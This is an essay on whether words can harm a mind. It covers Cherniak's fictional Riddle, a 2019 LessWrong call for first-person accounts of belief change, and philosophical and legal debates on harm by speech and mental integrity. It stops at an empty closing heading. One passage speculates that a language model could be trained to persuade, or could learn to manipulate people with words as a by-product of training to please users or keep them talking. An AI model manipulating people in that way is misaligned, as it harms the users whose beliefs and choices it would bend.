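# Can a sentence harm a mind? First-person accounts of belief change and persuasion by language models

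## The idea of a mind-altering sentence and the 2019 call for personal examples

A mind-altering sentence is a piece of language that changes or damages the mind of whoever takes it in, through its meaning alone. The mildest examples are ordinary remarks that turn out to matter, such as a doctor's warning that leads someone to quit smoking. The most extreme example comes from fiction and is a text that harms anyone who understands it. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in the extreme case because a machine that writes might produce such a text even though no human author has. Psychologists and philosophers have mostly studied milder cases, which they describe as persuasion or manipulation. Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is roughly influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning,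 though its definition is disputed.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined the extreme case in a short story, "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution", which Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett included in their 1981 anthology *The Mind's I*. The story is written as an official report on an epidemic. A computer researcher is found in a coma at his terminal, and people who go through his work to find the cause fall into comas too. The comas come from understanding a piece of information called the Riddle. One possible explanation in the story draws on logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving things about numbers, if it is strong enough, leaves some statement that the rules can neither prove nor disprove. The Riddle may be a statement of that sort for the human mind, which jams when it encounters it.

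Unlike a cruel remark or terrible news, the Riddle does not depend on trust in the speaker or a special weakness in the reader. The analogy with Gödel is weaker than it looks, because his statement does not harm the system it belongs to. The system cannot settle that one question but can still prove other statements. A program that crashes on one odd input is a closer comparison, but such an input exploits the exact construction of one program, and two human brains differ far more than two copies of a program do. Later fiction has used the idea without the logic. In Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992), a visual pattern wrecks the brains of programmers who look at it.

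### GPT-2 and the LessWrong form

For a long time, one obstacle to the idea was that somebody would have to write the text. In February 2019, the company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to write text in reply to text. During training, the program repeatedly guesses the next word or piece of a word in a passage, then adjusts its internal numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. After enough rounds, it can continue almost any opening for several paragraphs. OpenAI at first released only a smaller version because it was concerned that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam.

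Those worries were mundane, but a program that writes fluent prose at almost no cost removes the need for a human author. In principle, someone could have it write a million candidate sentences, test them on readers, and keep whichever had the largest effect.

GPT-2 itself was poorly suited to writing a mind-altering sentence. Around the first of April 2019, an account named GPT2 began commenting on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The moderators' mock-stern notice, *User GPT2 has a warning for violating frontpage commenting*, quotes one of its comments, which includes the line "It sounds like you're describing an unfair epistemology that's too harsh to be understood". The account commented so often that the moderators added a setting to hide it. Its prose read smoothly to anyone skimming, which some readers found unnerving. *GPT-3*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen,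 puts GPT-2's 2020 successor at 116 times its size. Today's models are much stronger, and experiments are needed to determine how persuasive they are.

On 23 March 2019, about a week before the GPT2 account appeared, Duncan Sabien, a writer and regular contributor to LessWrong, posted a question there. The mirror site GreaterWrong lists it as "Willing to share some words that changed your beliefs/behavior?", with 28 points and four comments. GPT-2 had made Sabien curious about what powerful speech looks like in ordinary life, though he doubted that the mind-warping sentences of fiction and some AI scenarios were a real danger.

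So he made an online form and asked people for first-person accounts of what had changed their belief or behaviour, and how. The change had to be serious and caused by something a person said. His example was a declaration of love after which the hearer suddenly gives the speaker far more time and attention, or far less. He hoped for at least a thousand replies and estimated that each would take about five minutes. Replies were anonymous, and people could restrict how he used them. Anyone who had forgotten the exact words could summarise them. People could also fill in the form more than once, so there might have been fewer respondents than replies.

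The "or far less" in the example of the declaration of love matters, because the same three words can make one hearer want to be closer to the speaker and another want to leave. Their effect depends largely on who says them, to whom, and the relationship between the two up to then. The effect of Cherniak's Riddle doesn't depend on circumstances in this way, so if most of the replies resembled Sabien's own example, they would have told him little about anything like the Riddle.

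### One remark or a whole conversation

Sabien called the things he was collecting speech acts, a philosophical term for what people do by saying something, such as promising, warning or declaring love. Words alone are not enough to perform one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a sleeper who mutters a promise to climb the Eiffel Tower has not promised anything. The words also don't always determine which act a speaker has performed. For example, "you will regret this" may be a forecast or a threat. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this further dimension the force of an utterance. He used a separate term, perlocution, for an utterance's effects on the hearer, such as frightening or convincing them, and these effects are, strictly speaking, what Sabien was looking for.

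Sabien's instructions allowed for a long conversation with a chain of convincing points, which the respondent could summarize. A commenter who liked the project asked why, if a whole conversation counts as one speech act, the limit should be a single conversation. A student who changes their mind over a semester in a speech club has presumably done so because of many remarks on many evenings. Since Sabien's interest came from GPT-2 and the idea of a dangerous sentence, the commenter thought the project should focus on a particular sentence, or a few, after which the hearer held a different belief.

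The commenter was right that a mixed collection would inflate any count of powerful sentences, because a reply that compresses three hours of talk into one line looks the same in a spreadsheet as a reply about one line. But throwing out the conversations would be a mistake. Friends and partners very probably change people's minds more than any single message from a stranger does, and their influence is limited by the time they have. A machine that converses has no such limit. It would be better to ask each respondent whether the change came from one remark, one conversation or a long series of conversations, and to keep the answers separate.

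The commenter then guessed that the sentences people reported would fall into four types, and made up deliberately silly examples for them:

- New information, credible enough to tip the balance. A trusted friend says that they saw your partner cheating with their own eyes.
- A summary that puts in order what the hearer already believed, so that the whole picture becomes more convincing. A left-wing friend at a party strings together low taxes on the rich, the financial crisis and the buying of politicians, and concludes that you should go over to communism.
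- A view offered where the hearer's own was only loosely held. A friend at lunch tells you to take the pizza instead of the salad.
- Relief from shame or guilt about a belief that the hearer already had. A politician announces that everyone knows a certain minority is to blame.

The commenter argued that in the party and politician cases, the hearer already holds the belief and only notices it or stops hiding it. In the cheating partner and pizza cases, the evidence changes, and the belief changes with it. The commenter therefore predicted, with 65% confidence, that summaries and permissions would sound incredibly banal to an outsider, while new information and casual suggestions would sound like they might well change a mind, but only once the outsider knew the context. The commenter thought the form did not gather enough context to tell, and that context was the most important thing about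 such sentences in both fiction and life.

The prediction would be easy to test by showing the sentences to strangers without the stories behind them and asking how much each would move them. If a sentence upended one person's life but doesn't move a hundred strangers, that is good evidence that words can matter a great deal to somebody, but also evidence against that sentence having power over people in general. Each of the four types works through what the hearer already knows, feels or half believes, so a text like Cherniak's fits none of them. That may be because no such text exists, or because the commenter was sorting persuasion and had no reason to think about injury. The declaration of love doesn't fit neatly either. It tells the hearer about the speaker's feelings, but it also changes how the two people stand to each other, and the hearer may act differently afterwards without having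 revised any general opinion. The commenter set behaviour aside as a separate problem.

Sabien replied that he liked the breakdown but that his method could not draw those distinctions. He described the form as an "80/20" effort, meaning one that gets most of the value from a small part of the work, and said its purpose was to find out whether a more rigorous investigation was worth doing. A loose method is acceptable for that purpose, provided that somebody looks at the replies. No write-up of the replies or count of respondents seems to be public.

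### Three claims about harm by words

Sabien asked about "some belief or behavior". *Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences*, a 2025 reply by psychologists to their critics, distinguishes descriptive beliefs and behaviour from attitudes. A descriptive belief is about how things are. An attitude places something on a scale from good to bad, so by this definition "Japanese cars are good" is an attitude, not a descriptive belief. Behaviour is what others could observe a person doing, such as studying, attending an event or taking a medicine. It doesn't include how well the person does it, such as their grade on a test. Someone who hears a declaration of love may come to believe that the speaker loves them, think more warmly of the speaker, and start to telephone every evening. Any of these may happen without the others. People also profess some beliefs to belong to a group, and these may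 be easier to change and have less effect on what they do.

Changing a mind, moreover, is not the same as harming it. The doctor's warning does the smoker good. Talk of dangerous sentences tends to run together three claims about harm that need very different evidence:

1. Some sentence harms some person at some moment.
2. Some sentence harms nearly everyone who understands it.
3. A language model could find or write harmful sentences reliably.

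One well-documented case would establish the claim about a single person, and if any deep distress counts as harm, such cases are common. Philosophers debate whether the words or the facts behind them do the harm when someone learns of a death. First-person accounts of the sort Sabien wanted bear mainly on the claim about a single person. Their weakness is that people who say a remark changed them cannot observe how their lives would have gone without it.

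Researchers get around this with a randomised experiment. They randomly assign people either to read a text or to join a control group, which reads nothing or something unrelated. The groups should then be alike on average in every other respect, so a difference afterwards that is too large to be luck must come from the text. Persuasion researchers often report the result as a percentage-point effect, which is the average shift on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement compared with the control group. If readers of an essay average 56 and the control group averages 52, the effect is four points.

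An average shift of four points could mean that every reader moved by four, or that one in ten moved by forty and the rest did not move. A small average therefore does not rule out that a sentence could radically change a particular person's mind. Even when someone gives a striking account of such a change, the same sentence may have little effect on the next reader.

Evidence against the claim about nearly everyone is much easier to find. Anyone who understands a supposedly ruinous text and is unharmed counts directly against the claim. Millions of advertisers, politicians and preachers already compete to write short texts that move as many people as possible, and even their great successes leave most of the audience unchanged. Evolution also gives us good reason to expect no easy tricks, because humans have always lived among others who stood to gain by manipulating them, and anyone a stranger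 could ruin with a few words would have been at a severe disadvantage. This argument is weaker against a text unlike anything our ancestors heard, which is what Cherniak imagined.

The claim about language models could be true even if the claim about nearly everyone is false, because a model could write a different sentence for each reader, based on that reader's history and fears. Some people who think about advanced AI expect fifty or a hundred words written for one person to have far more effect than the best possible words for the general public. "Reliably" is the hardest condition to meet, because the model would have to succeed with people chosen beforehand, whereas a collection of anecdotes contains only the successes.

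A language model could be trained to persuade by having it talk to paid participants and learn from what they say they think afterwards. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for five million hours of conversation, or thirty million ten-minute chats. But what people say straight after a chat is a poor guide to what they will believe or do a month later, so the model would learn to elicit those answers, not necessarily to change people's minds for long. No respectable laboratory could train a model to harm people this way. If a model did learn to harm people with words, it would probably be as a by-product of training for something else, such as pleasing users or keeping them in conversation.

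## Philosophical arguments on whether words can harm a mind

The 1897 English case *Wilkinson v Downton* may be a well-documented example of harm by words. As a practical joke, Downton told a publican's wife that her husband had broken both legs in an accident and that she should fetch him. She went into violent shock, vomited and was ill for weeks, and for a time her sanity seemed at risk. Nothing in her earlier health explained the reaction. The court made Downton pay £100 for the harm.

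A few false words from Downton seem to have made a healthy woman ill. People who reject that description rarely dispute the facts of such cases. Some argue that the hearer's own mind does the damage, and others that a speaker isn't responsible for what a hearer makes of his words. Even those who agree that Downton harmed her may disagree about what the harm was.

### When a change of mind is a harm

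The simplest argument that words can harm runs as follows:

1. Something harms a person if it sets back her interests.
2. The state of a person's mind is among her interests.
3. Some sentences make the state of a hearer's mind worse.
4. So some sentences harm a hearer.

The first premise comes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who distinguished harm from hurt, meaning pain or distress, in *Harm to Others* (1984). The philosopher Susan Brison illustrates the distinction with two examples in *Speech, Harm, and the Mind-Body Problem in First Amendment Jurisprudence* (1998). An immunisation may hurt for a moment, but it doesn't harm someone who has chosen to have it. Slander can harm a man by ruining his reputation even if he never hears of it and feels nothing. So words can harm a person without harming his mind.

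It is harder to say what makes the state of a mind worse. One answer, the comparative one, is that a sentence harms a hearer if her life goes worse than it would have if she hadn't heard it. A second answer is serious distress. A third is false belief, since people want to know the truth even when it makes no practical difference. A fourth is damage to the capacity to reason, which is closest to what Cherniak's Riddle does to its readers.

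Downton's joke did some of each, so it doesn't help in choosing among the four accounts, but a true and devastating piece of news does separate them. Suppose a widower has a few days to live, and his brother tells him, truthfully, that his wife loved another man throughout their forty years of marriage. The widower spends his last days in misery. On the distress account, the brother's sentence harmed him badly. On the false-belief account, it did him good, because it corrected the largest error of his life. On the account based on the capacity to reason, it did him no harm, since he reasons as well as before and is miserable partly because he draws the right conclusions. On the comparative account, the answer depends on what makes a life go well. If only the way a life feels from the inside matters, the news made him worse off. If it also matters whether his happiness rests on something real,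 then the marriage had already harmed him and his brother only told him about it, though it is hard to see what good the knowledge does him with so little time left.

The comparative account has another difficulty. Suppose the widower's daughter was going to tell him the same thing an hour later. He would then have been nearly as miserable without the brother's remark, so on this account the remark was almost harmless, even though it plainly caused his misery. Philosophers call this problem pre-emption, and it arises equally for physical harms such as gunshot wounds.

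None of the four accounts seems complete, so it is probably best to treat them as different kinds of harm and to say which one is meant. For example, announcements of a death are all harmful if harm means distress, but if it means false belief, most of them are harmless and successful flattery is harmful.

Someone might accept all this and still deny the third premise, on the ground that the harm comes from the facts and words only report them. Downton's joke is a good counterexample, because the accident he reported never happened. The objection has some force when the news is true, since a woman will grieve for her husband whether a policeman tells her he has died or she finds him herself. The fair comparison is between two ways of learning the same fact. If a brutal telling leaves her worse off a year later than a kind one would have, the words account for the difference.

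Grief leaves most people's minds in working order, too. Bad news harms a person through her mind without damaging it, whereas the Riddle damages the mind itself. The illness that followed Downton's joke falls between the two, and most of the philosophical dispute is about such cases.

### Blows and words

In October 1996, the US Supreme Court heard *Schenck v. Pro-Choice Network*. Anti-abortion protesters were objecting to a court order that kept them fifteen feet away from people entering an abortion clinic. During the hearing, Justice Antonin Scalia recited the proverb about sticks and stones and added "That's the First Amendment", meaning the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech. The protesters' lawyer agreed with him. Brison opened her article with this exchange, though she conceded that an impromptu remark was not a fair statement of Scalia's whole position. The assumption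 that interested her goes roughly like this:

1. The state may restrict acts that injure people physically.
2. Speech injures a hearer, if at all, only through her mind.
3. So the state may not restrict speech because of the injury it does to a hearer.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Even if all physically injurious acts are open to restriction, other acts could be too, just as a rule requiring licences for dogs doesn't exclude requiring them for cats. The argument would work only if physical injury were the sole ground for restriction, which the law of slander already contradicts.

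Brison also denied that physical and mental injuries differ as much as the proverb implies. Sticks sometimes graze without breaking bones. She pointed to post-traumatic stress disorder, a lasting illness that can follow a terrifying experience, and to emotional reactions that electrodes on the skin can detect. Jeremy Bentham had listed ways one pain can be worse than another, such as how certain it is, how soon it will come and whether it tends to bring more pain. Brison held that these don't separate mental pain from physical pain.

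The link between mind and body gives this argument little support. Most philosophers of mind accept that a change in someone's mind involves some change in the brain, but that is as true of learning a telephone number as of hearing an insult, so it doesn't by itself show that insults are comparable to punches. The two can be compared by how severe the injury is, how long it lasts, and whether the victim could have avoided it. By those measures some insults are worse than some punches, which is all Brison needs to refute the proverb.

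In *Hate Speech and the Mind-Body Problem*, Charles Collier (2001) attacked her article as an example of "postmodern censorship theory". He reduced her argument to the claim that mind and body are intimately connected, so hate speech that distresses the mind also distresses the body, and should therefore have no more constitutional protection than a physical crime such as assault. In that form, the conclusion does not follow. Two acts can cause the same injury and still deserve different treatment if one of them also does something worth protecting, and speech is how people inform each other and criticise their governments. Someone could therefore accept the claims about mind and body without wanting to change the First Amendment.

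Collier's version is cruder than Brison's original, which specified that a restriction must not cause greater harm than it prevents, and so allows the benefits of free speech to count against it. In her reply, *Speech and Other Acts* (2004), Brison wrote that she advocated neither postmodernism nor censorship and would have thought "postmodern censorship" an oxymoron. She traced Collier's phrase to an article by Steven Gey. Gey had credited it to Kathleen Sullivan, but she hadn't used it in the article he cited. Sullivan had argued that people who want more regulation of speech deserve a better answer than a reflexive appeal to free speech as an article of faith.

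The exchange is about what the law should do, and showing that words cause harm does not settle that question. Steinhoff (2023), who opposes further limits on speech, points out in *Against the Harm Argument for Censorship* that American law knowingly protects a good deal of harmful speech. The Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that the state may punish incitement only if the speaker intends to cause lawless action that is imminent and likely. In 1982 the court protected a speaker who had warned African Americans not to shop at racist stores, or "we're gonna break your damn neck". Some violence followed, but not soon enough to count as imminent. A person can therefore believe that words do serious harm and still oppose every new restriction on them, and can also support a restriction for reasons unrelated to harm.

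Steinhoff also objects to the evidence used by the philosopher Ann Cudd, who had argued that slurs and similar speech can cause trauma and that research on trauma suggests physical damage to the brain. In one study she cited, experimenters repeatedly injected rats with oil or confined them in bags for three hours a day for a week. Another used brain scans of people who had been through rape, assault, childhood maltreatment, terrorist attacks or combat. Steinhoff points out that neither study examined the effects of slurs. He adds that if a lecture could cause brain damage, audience members would be entitled to shoot the lecturer in self-defence.

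The point about the lecturer is less persuasive than the point about the rats. Deadly force in self-defence is justified only by the threat of a serious and probable injury, and someone can believe that words occasionally do grave damage without believing that any particular lecture is likely to. But Steinhoff is right that findings about rape and combat don't carry over to slurs. Showing that they do would require studying people who had heard slurs.

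*Free Speech Consequentialism*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, takes a narrower position. It proposes that courts should weigh the harms of speech sparingly and count only those that resemble harms caused by conduct. Weeks of illness would qualify, since a blow or a poison could also have caused them, but the widower's misery probably wouldn't.

### The hearer's part in the harm

The proverb also suggests that people whom words hurt have let the words hurt them. Spelled out, the thought is this:

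1. Words affect a hearer only if she chooses to accept them or to react to them.
2. If one person's free choice comes between another person's act and an injury, whoever made the choice bears all the responsibility.
3. So speakers bear no responsibility for injuries that their words do to hearers.

T. M. Scanlon defended a more modest view in his 1972 article "A Theory of Freedom of Expression". He argued that the state could never justify restricting speech by citing either the harm of coming to hold a false belief because of what someone said or the harm people do after speech persuades them that a harmful act is worth doing. His reason was that autonomous people see themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action, so they could not give the state authority to protect them from bad arguments. The principle doesn't cover someone who supplies the means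 for a harmful act. Scanlon's example was a misanthrope who publishes a recipe for making nerve gas in the kitchen.

This limits the reasons that a state may give, and a speaker may have done real harm even where the state has to leave him alone. It wouldn't protect Downton either, because his victim suffered much more than a false belief. Scanlon later decided that even the modest version was too strong. In "Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression" (1979), he gave up treating autonomy as an absolute barrier, partly because it would prevent a state from regulating deceptive advertising. Audiences have an interest in making up their own minds and in having good conditions for forming beliefs, and he now thought that these interests had to be weighed together with those of speakers and bystanders.

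The second premise of the general argument is false. Brison, following Robert Nozick, calls the mistake the "bucket theory" of responsibility, which holds that there is a fixed amount of responsibility, so the more one person bears, the less is left for everyone else. But if a woman talks her brother into burning down a neighbour's house, he is fully to blame for the fire, and she is still to blame too.

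The premise about choice is doubtful as well. Brison points out that people can't choose what they see when they open their eyes, or decide to stop believing that the sun will rise tomorrow. She also thinks we can consistently hold a man responsible for hitting someone who insulted him while accepting that he couldn't help his anger. She takes up a further point from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, that when we say someone could have controlled a reaction, we are partly saying that they should have.

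The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a version of the premise for distress. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), she separated distress that comes from a belief, such as learning that a rival has got the job, from distress that doesn't, such as the sound of fingernails on a blackboard. She argued that people have a right that others not cause them the second kind of distress, but no such right against the first. One consideration in favour of this is that people can steel themselves against what they hear, but boxers learn to take a punch and that doesn't give strangers permission to hit them. People also need some warning to steel themselves, which practical jokers don't give.

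John Greenman, a lawyer, went further and made the hearer's choice part of the definition of communication. His *On Communication* (2008) begins with a rough definition that is too broad, under which an act communicates if its purpose is to convey a state of mind and it uses means that people recognise as serving that purpose. Prescribing the antidepressant Prozac would count as communication, because the drug is meant to change how people feel. So would giving a friend ecstasy to show him what it is like, or splicing a single frame of a popcorn advertisement into a film to sell more popcorn to an audience that doesn't notice the frame. American courts don't treat such things as speech, and in 1990 a Nevada court said that subliminal messages weren't speech in a lawsuit against the heavy-metal band Judas Priest.

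Greenman argues that Prozac and the popcorn frame aren't speech because they leave the recipient no choice. He rejects harm as the explanation, since a harmless drug still wouldn't be speech, and a Nazi march is speech even though it may cause a lot of fear. He adds that speakers don't have to share the state of mind they convey, since liars don't. In his view, communication occurs when one person conveys a thought to another who can freely choose whether to accept it.

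When someone a mother trusts tells her "your son is dead", she can't decline to understand the sentence, because understanding one's own language is about as involuntary as seeing. If the speaker is reliable and plainly serious, she can't really decline to believe it either, and she will grieve whether she wants to or not. Read strictly, Greenman's definition implies that nobody has ever communicated a death to a parent, which is absurd. So "freely accept" must mean something weaker, perhaps that she accepts the message using the same faculties she would have used to reject it from a known liar.

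On that weaker reading, Greenman has a decent account of how a sentence differs from a pill, but the account no longer excuses the speaker. Downton relied on his victim's faculties working properly. She understood him, had no reason to doubt him, and reacted as an affectionate wife would. A text like Cherniak's Riddle does its damage at the moment of understanding, so a reader has no chance to reject it. By Greenman's definition, it would fall outside communication, along with the Prozac and the popcorn frame, and a defence of free speech based on the hearer's choice wouldn't apply to it.

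Susan Hurley's *Bypassing Conscious Control* uses psychology to attack the same premise. Her subject was violence in the media, where the victims are usually third parties. Research on imitation led her to doubt that responses to speech are as autonomous as liberals tend to assume. She argued that if people's surroundings compromise their autonomy, individuals and society should share accountability for the effects of speech. Experiments are needed to determine how much of people's behaviour is imitation of this sort.

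### Influence through reasons and influence around them

Persuasion in the broad sense includes both honest arguments and confidence tricks. An honest persuader gives reasons and lets the hearer weigh them. When philosophers call a confidence trick manipulation, they often mean that it influences the hearer in some other way, as a pill would.

The legal theorists Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel used this contrast to propose a new crime. In "Crimes Against Minds" (2014), they asked whether it isn't a bit strange that cutting someone's hair may be a criminal offence while deliberately causing mental suffering often isn't. They argued for a right to mental self-determination that would include freedom from severe interference by the state or other people. Their examples of interference are a restaurant that spikes its drinks with an appetite stimulant, an online shop that uses subliminal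 images, and someone who secretly alters a person's brain activity through an implanted electrode.

Bublitz and Merkel argue that whether it is permissible to influence a mind depends heavily on how the influence reaches it. A drug or an electric current acts on the brain directly. Words reach the hearer through her senses, and her own mind processes them, so she can normally notice what is happening and object. They therefore consider direct interventions without consent generally suspect and words usually permissible. Subliminal images are an exception, because they come in through the eyes but give the viewer no chance to object.

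This test is difficult to apply to actual words. Downton falsely told his victim that her husband was hurt, and she correctly inferred that she must go to him, so the lie didn't bypass her reasoning. Because of cases like this, definitions of manipulation usually mention exploiting someone's reasoning as well as bypassing it. But a salesman who tells a customer only the true facts that favour the sale also exploits her reasoning, and people disagree about whether he manipulates her. A warm tone of voice also influences people without giving them a reason for anything, yet hardly anyone objects to it.

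Thomas Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, does not base his argument on a right against manipulation. He thinks the boundaries of manipulation are too contested and that it may not be a single thing that anyone could have a right against. It also excludes some obvious wrongs. On one influential account, manipulating people means getting them into a false, irrational or otherwise faulty state of mind. On that account, a neuroscientist who secretly used electrodes to give someone a true and sensible belief would not be manipulating them, though he would certainly be doing something wrong.

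Douglas instead uses the concept of interference. If I make you believe that it will rain by stimulating the right part of your brain, I interfere with your mind, whereas if I convince you by telling you the forecast, I only influence you. He places deception, threats, rhetorical technique and suggestive association in a large grey area between the two. He sets these cases aside at first and counts something as interference only if it changes a mental state by purely physical means.

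His argument for a right against interference is an inference to the best explanation. Your housemate Lucien has been gloomy and refuses to see a counsellor, so you put electrodes on his head while he sleeps and lift his mood for a week. Most people would say that you have wronged him. Douglas then changes the story repeatedly, removing one explanation of the wrong each time:

- Perhaps you took away Lucien's control over his mood. But suppose that a brain tumour fixes his mood, so that he had no control to lose.
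- Perhaps you made his mood less independent of other people. But suppose that a barista has been spiking his coffee with a drug that causes the gloom, so that it was never independent.
- Perhaps you interfered with his later reasoning. But suppose that the drug makes him gloomy only in dreams that he never remembers, and that your electrodes make only those dreams less gloomy.
- Perhaps you interfered only with his body. But a current that changed his brain just as much and had no effect on his mind would seem less intrusive.

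Douglas concludes that we have reason to believe in a right against interference with the mind, because such a right explains the wrong in every version of the case. The argument is weakest in the final version, where you slightly improve a dream that Lucien will never recall. By then, a reader may no longer have a firm sense that anything is wrong beyond the electrodes on Lucien's head.

No sentence can interfere with a mind on Douglas's starting definition, because understanding a sentence is a mental process. But he thinks this definition is too narrow. In his last example, you improve Lucien's dreams by playing the buzz of a lamp that was in the room when he once received good news. This works only through sound and association, yet it still looks like interference. A word murmured to a sleeper could interfere in the same way. But if every influence that bypasses reasoning counts as interference,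 so does wearing perfume on a date. Douglas leaves the boundary to future work, and where it is drawn would determine how many cases of harm by words are also cases of interference.

### Whether a right to mental integrity adds anything

Such a right would protect what is usually called mental integrity. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, explain the idea by analogy with the body. If an intruder injects you with a little sterile salt water while you sleep, and it has no effect, he has wronged you without harming you. A right to mental integrity would similarly protect against interference that is harmless or even beneficial. Someone can also do harm without infringing the right, as the widower's brother did if telling the truth is never interference.

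They find three rationales for making it a legal right, and are careful to say that they aren't convinced that any of them succeeds:

- **Intuition.** A barista who slips a mild antidepressant into a sad customer's coffee seems to do something worse, or differently wrong, than one who slips an asthma drug into a wheezy customer's. Both interfere with the body, but only the antidepressant is meant to change the mind.
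- **Consistency.** Whatever justifies the right to bodily integrity also supports a right over the mind. If people own themselves, they own their minds at least as much as their bodies. If the purpose is to protect people's control over their own lives, hypnosis against someone's will threatens that control as much as a physical intrusion does.
- **Technology.** Lawmakers once assumed that nobody could reach into a mind, or that protecting the body would protect the mind as well. Magnets held just above the scalp can now alter pain or mood without touching anyone.

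The rationale from technology gives little support to a right against words, which are a very old means of influence. The other two rationales might cover some uses of language, but Douglas and Forsberg suspect that the means matter as well as the effect. If I make you retch by telling you a disgusting story, I don't violate your bodily integrity, but I would if I did it by spiking your drink. They also doubt that giving someone a persuasive argument would infringe their mental integrity, even if it greatly changed their mind and they hadn't consented to hear it.

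English criminal law depends more on the result. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, which they cite, excludes fear, distress and panic from actual bodily harm but includes recognised psychiatric illness if medical experts support it. In *R v Ireland* (1997), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man whose silent telephone calls had made three women ill, and Lord Steyn wrote that "a thing said is also a thing done". On this approach Downton's victim would have a strong case, but the widower would have none unless his misery became an illness. French criminal law is closer to Bublitz and Merkel's idea, because it prohibits exploiting people whose judgement has been worn down by serious or repeated pressure. One sentence would rarely count as such pressure.

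Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024), in *Neurorights in question*, doubt that anyone needs a separate right. Their main objection has this form:

1. A new right is worth having only if it explains wrongs that existing concepts leave unexplained.
2. Autonomy, manipulation, privacy, bodily rights, surveillance, harm and the exploitation of vulnerability already explain most of what is wrong with violations of mental integrity.
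3. So the new right is superfluous.

They also argue that some definitions are so broad that violations would be everywhere, which would trivialise the serious ones. They think that talk of rights relies too much on consent, as though people's agreement made it fine to alter their minds. And they object that the concept often conflates putting something into a brain with reading something out of it.

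Sean Aas, in *In defence of mental integrity*, replies that integrity, whether of bodies, territory or data, always involves a boundary that has to hold if some underlying system is to stay integrated. He argues that the boundary that matters for a mind differs from the one that defines our rights over our bodies, selves or lives, so a right to mental integrity may not be superfluous. The right also needn't forbid ordinary influence, because crossing a boundary without consent isn't always a trespass. A country, for example, remains intact even though tourists enter every day. Aas presents this as a sketch of what a full defence would need, and admits that the right faces many difficulties.

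If Aas is correct, whether words violate a person's mental integrity depends on whether her beliefs, memories and aims still work together afterward. Someone who spends months convincing his wife that she can't trust her own memory would be violating her mental integrity, but a stranger who shouts an insult from a car wouldn't. Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues take a similar view of brain technologies in *The mystery of mental integrity*. They would count a technology as a threat to mental integrity only if it bypasses reasoning in a way that reliably leaves people alienated from their own mental states. Gabriel Mendlow (2018), in *Why Is It Wrong to Punish Thought?*, describes the right as freedom from "direct and forcible manipulation", so almost nothing that people do to each other with words would violate it.

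Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel have the stronger argument about words. Deceit and harm are enough to explain what Downton did wrong, and cruelty is enough to explain what the husband did wrong. A separate right is most useful where there is neither harm nor a lie, as with Lucien's dreams, and cases involving words are seldom like that.

There may be an odd exception if a mind can extend into objects outside the body, a theory that Tesink, Douglas and colleagues consider in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (2024). The standard example is Otto, a man with dementia who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook and looks up a museum's address there as others would recall it. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, then somebody who writes a false address in it has put a belief into his memory without his hearing, understanding or accepting anything. It is open to dispute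 whether this is a discovery about minds or a reason to reject the theory, but tampering with the notebook would seriously wrong Otto either way.

### True statements that do harm

True information can do harm, just as Downton's lie did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom collected examples in a 2011 article, "Information Hazards". He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Many of his examples involve information that helps people injure others, like Scanlon's recipe for nerve gas. In others, the person harmed is the one who learns the truth. A reader who learns the ending of a detective novel loses the suspense. A witness who learns who committed a murder may become the next target. Bad news causes misery, and a truthful list of a drug's side effects can bring on some of them in patients who expect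 them (a nocebo effect).

There is a respectable argument that this shouldn't happen. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected success of an ideally rational person's choices. Let *a* stand for the possible actions, *e* for the possible findings, P for probability and E[*u*] for the expected value of the outcome. Then

Σ P(*e*) · max E[*u*(*a*) | *e*] ≥ max E[*u*(*a*)]

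The left side is what she can expect if she looks first and then picks the best action given what she finds, and the right side is what she can expect if she has to pick now. Looking first cannot be worse on average, because she could always ignore what she finds.

Suppose a woman has a 30% chance of having a disease. Treatment is worth 10 points to her if she is ill and −4 if she isn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. Without a test, treatment is slightly better than doing nothing, with an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2 points. With a free test, she takes the treatment only if she needs it, so she can expect 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. The test is therefore worth 2.8 points.

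Good's proof includes only the effects that information has through her choices. If knowing she is ill would cause her dread worth 12 points, the expected dread is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, and she does better to take the treatment without finding out. (This ignores the relief of a good result.) The proof also leaves out the danger to the murder witness, which comes from other people reacting to what he knows. The dying widower has few choices left for information to improve. So true information can harm even a perfectly rational hearer if she cares how she feels or others care what she knows.

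One of Bostrom's categories, the neuropsychological hazard, comes close to fiction. It covers information that does damage because of some peculiarity in how human brains work. The familiar example is flickering images that trigger seizures in people with a certain form of epilepsy, but these act through light, and the victim doesn't have to understand anything. The Riddle would be a sentence that exploited such a peculiarity through its meaning. Such a sentence is logically possible, but Bostrom's article doesn't suggest that one exists.

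The arguments show that words can harm a mind, that the hearer's part in the harm doesn't absolve the speaker, and that true statements can also do harm. Downton's joke shows that a hoax can make someone ill, but not whether one hoax in ten does so or one in a million. Reasoning about responsibility or integrity can't establish that rate, who is most at risk, or whether particular words matter more than who says them. Brison thought that first-person accounts by victims of racist abuse could change how people understand its harm, as the testimony of rape victims had recently done for rape. She also cited a warning by the legal scholar Martha Minow that such accounts tend to prompt more claims of victimhood, sometimes from the people who did the victimising, and added that not all of the accounts deserve equal belief.

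## Studies of remembered messages and sudden changes of life

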